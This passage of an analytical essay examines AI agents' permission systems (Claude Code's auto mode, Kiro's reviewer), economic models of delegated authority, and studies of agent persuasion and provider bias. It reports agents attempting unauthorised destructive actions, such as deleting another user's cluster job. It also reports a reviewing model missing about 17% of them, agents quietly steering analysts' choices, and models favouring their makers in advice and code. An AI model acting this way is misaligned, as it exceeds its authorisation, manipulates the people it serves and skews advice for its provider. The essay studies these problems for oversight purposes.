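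Users can also set limits in plain language. If a user writes that the agent must not release the software until she has reviewed it, the reviewing model blocks the release until she lifts the limit herself, even if the agent concludes that she has finished her review. But Claude Code doesn't store her sentence as a rule, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses the older part of a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a formal rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

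Often no such rule is available. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code. An automatic classifier matched only 16.6% of these rules to a built-in control that could enforce them, and labels from human annotators suggest the true share is lower. For example, no permission rule can enforce "never commit secrets", because permission rules don't inspect what a file contains. Mara could write a rule that blocks all mail to her sister's address, but she would have to rely on a model's judgment to stop the agent from mentioning their father's diagnosis.

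### Danger and consent

The reviewing model has to judge how much harm an action could do and whether the user has authorised it. It reads what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanations. Only what the user asked for counts as authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewing model should block this, since the job might belong to someone else. If Mara tells her agent to cancel her appointment in a week when she has two, the agent could make the same mistake.

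Anthropic tested the reviewing model on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted dangerous actions beyond what the user had authorised. The model let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. In one case, a user had told Claude to clean up a proposed change to shared code, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

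These are mistakes about who had the right to decide. The model correctly identified what the command would do but treated it as one the user had already approved.

With 52 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which is probably what users most need a reviewer to catch.

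Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by accepting more needless blocks. The review has two stages, a fast check that leans towards blocking and a slower one that reconsiders whatever the fast check flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast check wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the fast check alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, while the two together missed 17%. The designers of the Electric Elves made a similar choice when they set Friday's penalties.

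According to Claude Code's current documentation, a user who writes "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) has approved nothing unless she also names the branch. Her approval then covers one action, unless she says it applies to later ones too. This strictness should prevent some of the misreadings, but it also requires her to know in advance which details make an action dangerous.

### How well people review

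The case for auto mode depends on how badly people answer permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of them, and in August that they approved 97%. The company blames *approval fatigue*, in which people facing repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, though. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a user who read each one carefully might also approve 97% of them.

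The company also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of single actions. People may well read plans more carefully, but the difference could arise even if they were equally attentive to both. A plan contains many decisions, and if each had an independent 3% chance of being unacceptable to the user, a plan with sixteen of them would contain at least one unacceptable decision about 39% of the time. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it, since the agent then keeps planning.

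Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

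Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue evidently matters, but it can't be the main reason for the testers' low overall refusal rate, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

In this experiment, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring human approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

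A programmer working on her own project might do better than the testers because she knows which folder holds the only copy of her work and would have to live with the damage. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, so spotting one required little knowledge of what the user wanted. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people could recognize danger. It provides little evidence about how well they judge consent, where the reviewing model made most of its mistakes in March.

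Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing real work, which partly answers the objection about the testers. But they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or type of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

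Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without a person. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the model probably catches more plainly dangerous commands than a typical user. But the comparison was with people who click through prompts, and an attentive user might do much better. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

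### Asking when the reviewer is unsure

Amazon added a similar reviewer, called "Approve for me", to its coding agent Kiro in November 2026. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users had approved 97.1% of Kiro's prompts in a one-week sample, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. In the same week, users started 13.4% of sessions with a setting that lets the agent run tools without asking.

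Kiro also applies the user's rules first and has a model, currently one of Anthropic's, review the actions that no rule covers. The main difference from Claude Code is that Kiro's reviewer can pass an action to the user when it is uncertain, as well as approve or block it. Claude Code's reviewer can only allow or block an action, and a blocked agent often tries something else before anyone asks the user.

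During one week of a trial inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. Of those, it settled about 97% without asking the user, nearly always by approving them, passed about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The model therefore sent about six actions in every thousand to a person, whereas in the earlier sample Kiro had asked for permission before 158 tool calls per thousand. The drop is clearly large, although the two samples may have covered different users and work, and users' own rules could produce further prompts.

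Kiro's reviewer approved roughly the same share of actions as people had. A 97% approval rate is therefore not enough to show that people click carelessly, since it would show the same about the model. The quality of either's review depends on which 3% of actions they stop, and Giri and Raina report no test of whether the reviewer stops the right ones.

Users have more reason to read the prompts when there are so few and each is about a doubtful case, but it is uncertain whether they do. The testers who had seen few prompts still approved most of the dangerous commands, but nobody had told them that a model had flagged those commands as suspicious.

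### Who chose auto mode

Auto mode went from a restricted preview to a default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the dates of the feature's release and general availability, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* describes the original restrictions. The later dates come from Anthropic's Claude Code changelog and its August announcement, updated in October.

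| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a preview on Team plans, where an administrator has to approve it first |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 28 September | Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in it on every plan |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans will start in it from the following week |

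In early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation still listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions. Organisations with a special configuration for US health data start in manual mode, as do unattended runs launched by a script. It is less clear how far the October change has gone. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry on it up to 12 November, but its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default in the newer version of the browser side panel.

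Anthropic's tests suggest that a model is better than a typical user at stopping dangerous commands. Choosing to have a model answer the permission prompts is a separate decision, and the tests don't show who should make it.

Some users chose auto mode themselves, while others had it set as their default by their employer or by Anthropic. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) recalls that he turned it on himself in June, knew what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong. He distinguishes this from the August default, which also applies to people who never thought about it. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic did the same for subscribers who had not set a default, and told them in a notice. Those who had picked another default could keep it, though Anthropic might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

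Claude Code also offers to switch modes while the user is deciding something else. In manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who meant to approve one command can then hand over most later approvals in the session. When Claude presents a plan, the first approval option usually switches to auto mode as well. One keyboard shortcut returns the session to manual mode, and a setting makes manual mode permanent.

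Making auto mode the default is defensible. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode gives people who had worked that way a reviewer they didn't have before. People who click "yes" from habit are also unlikely to look for a better setting, so a good default may help them more than a choice would.

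But a user who reads every command carefully loses her own check unless she notices the change and reverses it. The right mode for a user depends on how well she reviews commands, and the picture experiments give little reason to think people can judge this about themselves. The average result favours auto mode but doesn't show which users would do better without it.

Kiro's reviewer is off by default, so users who have it on will usually have chosen it. This lets users decide whether a second model answers their permission prompts, but people who click through prompts remain as unprotected as before. Neither company's announcement reports whether users ended up with the mode they would have chosen if they had understood both.

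Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although it still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. In Anthropic's earlier sample, Claude Code stopped much more often to offer a choice between approaches than to seek approval for an action. A user who accepts auto mode to avoid safety prompts may therefore also make fewer of the choices about what she wants. The reviewing model checks whether an action is dangerous and authorised, so it can approve a safe approach that she would have rejected.

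This matters more as the same arrangement spreads beyond code. Claude can now send email and manage calendars through a Microsoft 365 connection, if an administrator has enabled it, and some US subscribers can link their bank accounts to see balances and ask about their spending. The figures in Anthropic's August announcement cover only Claude Code, while Mara's agent spends most of its time on her money and messages. For browser tasks that involve money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises people to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider approving each action manually.

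## Keeping the right to choose while losing control of the choice

Mara can review every action herself, as Anthropic advises for tasks that involve money, and still have little influence on what happens. This happened when she tapped the first of three health insurers on her agent's list. It can also happen when she decides what to delegate, if the agent proposes a new scope for itself and she agrees.

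*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a boss can hold the right to decide (formal authority) while a subordinate effectively controls the decision (real authority). Bosses often approve whatever their subordinates propose. In the paper's model, real authority depends mostly on who knows more.

### A boss who knows less than her subordinate

A principal hires an agent to find a project. There are at least three candidates, and they look identical until somebody investigates. Some would be so harmful that a person who knows nothing about the candidates should choose none rather than pick at random. The principal studies the candidates and learns everything about them with probability $E$; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent also studies them and learns everything with probability $e$ and nothing otherwise. For both of them, a higher probability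 of learning requires more effort.

The principal and the agent may want different projects. If the principal's favourite is worth $B$ to her, the agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. Aghion and Tirole call $\alpha$ *congruence*, and it is above 0 and at most 1.

The principal can always overrule the agent. If she has learned about the projects, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent has, she approves its proposal, because on average that is better for her than doing nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

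$$EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The agent's real authority is the factor $(1-E)e$, which is the probability that the agent knows about the projects and the principal doesn't. With $E=0.1$ and $e=0.9$, it is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, so the agent settles 81% of cases even though the principal holds every right to decide.

If she gave the agent the formal right as well, and both studied the projects as carefully as before, surprisingly little would change.

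| Outcome | Principal holds the right | Agent holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's favourite goes ahead | 81% | 90% |
| The principal's favourite goes ahead | 10% | 1% |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 9% | 9% |

The right to decide affects the result only in the 9% of cases where the principal and the agent both know about the projects. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the principal loses $0.09\times0.2$, or 1.8%, of her favourite project's value by giving the right away.

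She will follow the agent even if its interests aren't very close to hers. When $\alpha$ is 0.2, she still approves its proposals, because a fifth of the best result is better than nothing. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the agent chose what she would have chosen.

A person who delegates can sometimes do better than approve blindly. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the projects would lose her money and the agent can prove which one. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. This works only with facts she can verify. Mara could refuse to let her agent book specialists until it shows her the clinics' own records of missed appointments, but she couldn't check a statement that it has "handled bookings well".

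### Why a better agent gets more control

The principal also decides how hard to study the projects. She continues until a little more study would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

$$(1-\alpha e)B=g_P'(E),$$

where $g_P'(E)$ is the cost of raising $E$ slightly. The left side shrinks when the agent knows more or wants what she wants, so she studies less.

As an invented example, let $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.8$, and suppose studying reduces her payoff by $E^2$. When the agent is informed half the time, her best choice is $E=0.30$ and the agent settles 35% of cases. When the agent is informed 90% of the time, she cuts $E$ to 0.14 and the agent settles 77%. About a third of that increase comes from her sensible decision to study less.

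She is also better off, because her expected payoff after the cost of studying rises from 0.49 to 0.74. In this model, a principal who does not value control for its own sake can lose it without anybody cheating and without losing anything she cares about.

Overload has a similar effect. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and Aghion and Tirole show that a firm may even want its bosses overloaded, because a subordinate who expects to get their way works harder to find good projects. Mara's agent presumably doesn't need this encouragement, so when she is busy, it gains control without trying any harder.

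When a decision is urgent, the principal also checks briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole add, without working it out formally, that an agent whose project mainly benefits itself might gain by proposing it late, though the principal could take the lateness as a warning. Mara's agent could make a proposal at a bad time without planning to. It would naturally suggest taking over her medical calendar the week her father goes into hospital, when she has the least time to think about it.

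### When the agent proposes its own scope

Aghion and Tirole write about projects, but their model fits changes of scope fairly well. Mara's agent might propose twenty changes over a few years, such as taking over dental bookings or handing back birthday presents. She would approve every change that was made, but with the same $E$ and $e$ as before, the agent's preference would settle about sixteen of the proposals, her own knowledge would settle two, and the scope would stay as it was in the other two.

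But $E$ and $e$ differ from one subject to the next. To judge a proposal, Mara needs to know whether she or the agent does better at that kind of decision, and how much she would mind giving it up. The agent has the better record of past results, but Mara knows without any research that she wants to write to her sister herself. Her $E$ is high for family mail and low for savings funds. Aghion and Tirole likewise predict that bosses keep the decisions they know well from long experience.

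Her $E$ for a subject will probably fall once she stops deciding about it, much as she may lose track of detergent prices.

The agent also influences the outcome through the proposals it doesn't make. If it never suggests giving the savings back, Mara has to think of that herself, and nothing prompts her to when the year is going well.

### Rights on loan

Mara can take any of these rights back. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that all delegation inside a firm is like this. A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. She can delegate only informally, through a *relational contract*, an unwritten understanding that both sides keep because they would lose more in future by breaking it than they would gain now. The subordinate keeps the decision right only as long as the boss chooses not to overturn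 the subordinate's decisions.

Mara seems to be in an even stronger position than the boss. If a boss keeps overruling people, they stop making an effort or leave. Mara can take back control of her savings tonight, and the agent will manage her calendar just as well tomorrow.

But the boss in this account chooses to hold back. Aghion and Tirole likewise distinguish rubber-stamping from the restraint of a superior who builds a reputation for overruling only in important matters. This superior sees that she would have preferred another project but doesn't overrule her subordinate. A superior who can't tell the projects apart has no such preference to act on. Both might overrule their subordinates equally rarely, so counting how often they do so might not reveal the difference.

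What the right of recall is worth to Mara depends on whether she finds out when to use it. Say there is a one-in-five chance each year that the agent gets worse at managing her savings, which would cost her 10 units of harm, while taking the job back would cost her 2 in time and trouble. (These numbers are invented too.) If she always notices in time, the right is worth

$$0.2\times(10-2)=1.6$$

units a year. If she relies on the agent's quarterly summary, and the summary reveals only half of such declines, the right is worth 0.8. It is worth nothing if the summary reveals none of them, even though she could use it any evening she liked.

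How much a person would lose by taking a job back also matters. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can stop a project once it is under way but loses something by doing so, and who therefore steps in only when letting the project continue would lose more. If Mara has forgotten so much about investing that she would lose 12 by taking over, she should leave the savings with the agent even when she knows it has got worse.

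She has some information of her own, since she can read her bank statement and her sister will complain about a strange letter. But to judge the scope, she needs to know how things would have gone if she had decided for herself, and she has only the agent's estimate of that.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Measuring real authority is hard. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom decisions benefit, or counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They warn that the count misleads when subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to refuse. Approval rates for permission prompts are similarly ambiguous.

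An experiment by Anthropic avoids this problem by assigning the agent's goal at random. The company's researchers published it on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider. Mediafax, which gives the fullest account, reports that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Fifty worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

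The analysts had to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether its advisory programme raised productivity and whether to expand it. On the way they made four choices about method:

- how to measure productivity, for example by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of input;
- how to compare the farms' results;
- whether to estimate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only for those in the programme;
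- how to weight the data.

Each choice had two reasonable options, and choosing between them affected the estimate of how well the programme worked. A coin toss decided which option the agent would promote each time, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where about 50% would have meant no influence. The figure ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Switching the coin from one side to the other raised the share of analysts choosing a given option from about 14% to about 86%. One would expect the same result if the agents had settled 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest independently of them.

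Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent promoted the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% said where the arguments came from. The others may have known the source and left it out, since people seldom credit their tools. The closing questionnaire gives better evidence that analysts misjudged the agent's influence. In it, 52% said the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who said its judgment had counted more, according to Obozrevatel.

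The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives statistical tests for the recommendation as a whole, which could also be to extend the programme temporarily. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect, was 0.037 in the simple comparison and 0.069 in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between participants. Both tests checked for an effect in one direction only. Testing in both directions would roughly double the p-values, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

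The researchers explain that by this stage the analysts had a numerical result to compare with a threshold, a 3–4% rise in productivity. This left less for the agent to influence directly, although its earlier advice may have affected the result.

The experiment covered one task in one profession with one model, and the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect, so the 86% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary work. The agents may also have been useful. Of the 50 analysts who used one, three made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. But the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agents may not explain either difference.

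None of the analysts decided what to delegate, so applying the result to delegation is an inference. If Mara faced ten close questions about whether she or the agent should handle something, then at the analysts' rate the agent would end up handling between eight and nine if it favoured itself each time, and one or two if it favoured her. The effect could well be smaller with an agent whose preferences nobody has strengthened, and Mara may care more about her own life than an analyst cares about an invented cooperative. But she is not an expert in dividing decisions, and she has nothing like the 3–4% threshold for judging a proposal.

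### Following good advice

The loss of control is easy to overstate. People often follow good advice without losing any authority, and Mara still decides what happens to her body when she follows her dermatologist's advice. TecnoAndroid makes this point about the analysts, who had two defensible options each time and heard a sound argument for one of them. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model also follows the agent's advice because that is her best option.

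People treat taking advice and handing over control differently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often (40% of the time) picked the adviser that argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Such an adviser is useful to someone who means to weigh its arguments and then decide. When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting one and 38% of choices about letting one act for them.

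They were evidently more careful about agents that act than about agents that advise. The analysts' results suggest that this caution may protect people less than they expect, because the agent's preference largely determined what the analysts chose, even though they had the final say on every choice.

To tell whether Mara is following good advice or has lost control, we need to know what she would have done if the advice had been different. Suppose she agrees to let the agent run her medical calendar. If she would have agreed just as readily had it proposed that she run the calendar herself, the agent made the decision. That can be harmless, as it would be if the choice were between two equally good detergents. So it also matters how she would have responded to a proposal that was bad by her own standard. If she would have refused to let the agent choose her surgeons, she still controls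 whether to delegate that choice.

The Anthropic experiment tested only the first of these. Its agents promoted only reasonable options, so it can't show whether the analysts would have rejected an unreasonable one. Perhaps the analysts controlled whether the analysis was sound, while the agents controlled which of several sound analyses the cooperative got. In scope-setting, that would still leave the agent a great deal of control, because there are many sensible ways to divide Mara's decisions, and they differ widely in how much she decides.

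Mara could also check whether her agent's advice depends on what she wants. *Behavioural feasible set* tests whether AI systems reverse a recommendation when circumstances give them a legitimate reason to, and argues that without such tests an organisation "cannot distinguish exercising judgement from inheriting one". In its experiments on management decisions, training a model to follow its vendor's values made it much less able to change its recommendation. Mara could tell her agent that choosing her own doctors now matters more to her than saving time. If it still proposes the same scope of delegation, the proposal probably didn't depend on her preferences.

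Examining her own thoughts is unlikely to be enough. An essay in The Transmitter points out that noticing a wrong suggestion is a different mental task from noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has shifted. Anthropic's researchers could see the analysts' switches because they had a record of the earlier opinions. Before she reads the agent's proposal, Mara could write down which decisions she wants to keep. She might still change her mind, perhaps for good reasons, but she would be able to see the change by checking what she wrote.

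An agent's leanings are hard to see in one proposal but can be easier to see in a long series. In the experiment, a coin toss kept the agents from consistently favouring either option. If Mara looks back over ten proposals and finds that all of them widened the agent's scope, the agent may have become better than she is at ten more kinds of decision. It may also have favoured itself throughout, either through an accident of training or because its provider earns more when the agent does more.

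## What providers gain when an agent advises widening its scope

When Mara asks her agent whether it should take over more of her savings, the agent's provider may earn money if the answer is yes. Many human advisers have the same conflict of interest. A garage that inspects her brakes also sells brakes, but she knows to be a little wary and can ask another garage. The agent's advice is harder to check because the agent keeps the records she would use to check it. The provider can also alter that advice for millions of users on the same day with a single change.

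An agent's advice to widen its scope can serve the provider's financial interest even if the agent has no financial motive. The provider can build its interest into the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message, into the model's training, or into the menus and defaults around the model.

### How revenue could reach the advice

Providers gain most directly from usage pricing. If Mara pays for each action, or for the computing behind it, every task she hands over brings in revenue. Commissions work similarly, but a shop or an airline pays them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, note that OpenAI has begun to place advertisements in ChatGPT. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cite an industry forecast that shopping through agents could bring in up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue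 by 2030.

A wider scope also helps the provider keep its customers. An agent that runs Mara's savings, calendar and medical bookings is harder to leave than one that reorders detergent, because a rival's agent would have more to learn. The agent can also read more of her mail and accounts, and the provider can use that data to improve the service and, if its terms allow, to train models or sell advertising.

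Training on user approval could have the same effect without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose users give a thumbs-up when an agent takes over a chore and give no rating when it hands one back. A model trained on those ratings will offer to take over more chores.

A provider can also widen the agent's scope without the agent advising it. It can change the default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default, or suggest the wider scope through a notice or a button.

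These channels create conflicting incentives for the provider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running Mara's agent costs the provider €8 a month in computing at its current scope and €14 at a wider one. Assume also that she stays a customer for 25 months unless the table lists a different period.

| How the provider earns | Total profit at the current scope | Total profit at the wider scope |
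|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of €20 a month | €300 | €150 |
| The same flat fee, but the wider scope keeps her for 50 months | €300 | €300 |
| Computing cost plus 50% | €100 | €175 |
| Flat fee, plus monthly commissions of €2 now and €10 at the wider scope | €350 | €400 |

Under a plain flat fee, the provider loses half its profit when the agent does more. Its total profit stays the same if the wider scope doubles the time Mara stays, and rises if she stays longer than that. So whether a company would prefer its agent to advise a wider scope depends on how it charges and how much longer that scope makes customers stay.

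### What companies charge for and promote

The best-documented cases again involve coding agents. When a user of Amazon's Kiro lets a model answer the permission prompts, Kiro charges the user's plan for each action it sends to the model, according to Giri and Raina. Amazon therefore recovers at least some of its costs, and may make a profit, when users stop answering the prompts themselves. But the feature is off by default, which suggests that the extra fees are not Amazon's main reason for offering it.

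In August, by contrast, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computing that auto mode's reviewing model needs, and it planned to do the same for business customers. The company now bears that cost itself, and users have one less reason to decline the mode.

Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to get more done. It says that among the Team and Enterprise customers that adopted the mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes. The announcement describes no random assignment, so people who already wrote a lot of code may have been quicker to switch. A companion piece, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In one example, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed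 code changes after it stopped at 5 a.m. If a customer pays by usage, the provider can also bill for the computing used during a seven-hour run like this one.

The same customer stories describe people who kept some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer reviews each action when the work affects other teams. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, the platform manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf with them. A company that only wanted the widest scope would be unlikely to publish these examples.

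All of this is evidence about incentives. It doesn't show that Claude or Kiro's model gives users biased advice about how much to delegate.

### Advice from an interested party

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that economists still use for this kind of advice. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender gives up nothing by sending the message, and the receiver can't verify it.

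In Mara's case, let $\theta$ be the share of her financial decisions that the agent should take by her own standard. The agent knows $\theta$, but Mara knows only that it lies between 0 and 1 and considers every value equally likely. She grants a share $y$. Her loss is $(y-\theta)^2$ and the agent's is $(y-\theta-b)^2$, so the agent always wants a share $b$ larger than $\theta$. This is the *uniform-quadratic* case, and both of them know the bias $b$.

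The agent can't simply report $\theta$, the right share. With a bias of 0.05, an agent that knows the right share is 40% would like Mara to grant 45%, so it would report 45%. Mara, knowing this, would subtract five points, so the agent would report 50% instead, and so on until the figure gave her no information.

Vague messages survive because exaggerating them overshoots. With a bias of 0.05, the agent can credibly use three:

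| The agent's advice | Shares for which it gives this advice | Share that Mara grants |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me do a little" | 0% to 13% | 7% |
| "Let me do some" | 13% to 47% | 30% |
| "Let me do most" | 47% to 100% | 73% |

Suppose the right share is 45%, but the agent would like 50%. Saying "some" gets it 30%, which is 20 points less than it wants, while saying "most" gets it 73%, which is 23 points more. It therefore says "some", which is accurate but imprecise advice.

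At each boundary between two messages, the agent has to be indifferent between them. In the uniform-quadratic case, this makes each range longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ ranges and the first has length $a$, they fill the whole interval when

$$Na+2N(N-1)b=1.$$

Since $a$ must be positive, the largest possible number of messages is the largest $N$ for which

$$2N(N-1)b<1.$$

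With $b=0.05$, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three are possible. With $b=0.25$, it is already 1 for two messages, so only one is possible. With only one message, the agent gives the same advice whatever it knows, so Mara learns nothing from it and should ignore it and grant half.

Because the ranges get longer towards the top, the advice is least precise when the agent asks for the widest scope. "Let me do most" covers anything from just under half of Mara's financial decisions to all of them. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) shows that this pattern can reverse when finding out the answer takes the adviser enough effort. An agent that already holds Mara's records needs very little effort, so the original pattern probably fits it better.

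The model also implies that Mara can do better by letting the agent choose the share, which is awkward for anyone who wants her to keep that choice. With a bias of 0.05 and three messages, the share she grants is typically off by about 13 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error), compared with five if the agent sets it. Even with a bias of 0.25, letting the agent decide leaves an error of 25 points, compared with 29 if she ignores it and grants half. Her suspicion is justified, but the information lost because of it leads to more error than the bias would. She can do better still by letting the agent choose up to a ceiling. With a bias of 0.25, a ceiling of 75% reduces the error to about 20 points.

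This argument for handing over the choice depends on the bias $b$ staying small and on Mara knowing its size. A provider could change the bias by changing its pricing after she had stopped checking. The model also omits any value in deciding for its own sake, and it represents the scope as a single number, as if every decision had the same stakes. Still, how wary she should be depends heavily on $b$, which no provider publishes.

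### Do models favour their makers?

Researchers have begun to measure something close to $b$ by changing one irrelevant detail in a question and comparing the answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

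Some models may have taken the question to be about the company's prospects, which would make its name relevant. That explanation doesn't apply to another test, in which the user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a duller, better-paid one at another, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Wrzesniewski and Dutton's 2001 paper on "job crafting" argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper as more favourable to leaving in the first case.

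The bias is visible only when someone compares many of these answers, because the papers each one cites are real and the summaries are defensible. Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but it still leaned towards Anthropic.

Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude first, and a model may show less bias only because its preferences are weaker, not because it is better at keeping them out of its answers. Still, the contrast between Claude and GPT suggests that a commercial interest doesn't produce biased advice by itself. OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic to want investors and staff, yet its models showed no bias in these two tests.

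Other work has found different kinds of favouritism. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some systems play down controversies about their own makers more than those about other companies. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), eight models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, although word association is very different from giving advice.

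In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), Catal, Wolf and colleagues gave models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation, which several companies offer in comparable form. They measured how much more often each model chose its own provider's service than did three models from companies with no stake in the choice.

| Model | Excess choice of its own provider's services, single piece of code | The same, as an agent building a whole project |
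|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

Of the ten models Catal and colleagues tested whose providers had a stake in the choice, six showed a significant bias towards their own provider when they wrote single pieces of code. All seven that they also tested as agents favoured their own provider, and the bias grew significantly for nearly all of them. It was therefore stronger when the model made more of the choices and the user saw fewer of them. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the bias for some and increased it for others.

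Early choices of service also carried over into later work. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus worked as an agent, it began with an Alibaba service in only 4.5% of projects. In those projects, Alibaba supplied 78% of the services in later, unrelated files. If Mara's agent first uses its provider's own payment service for her shopping, perhaps for a good reason, it may later use that service for her savings and medical bills only because it is already there.

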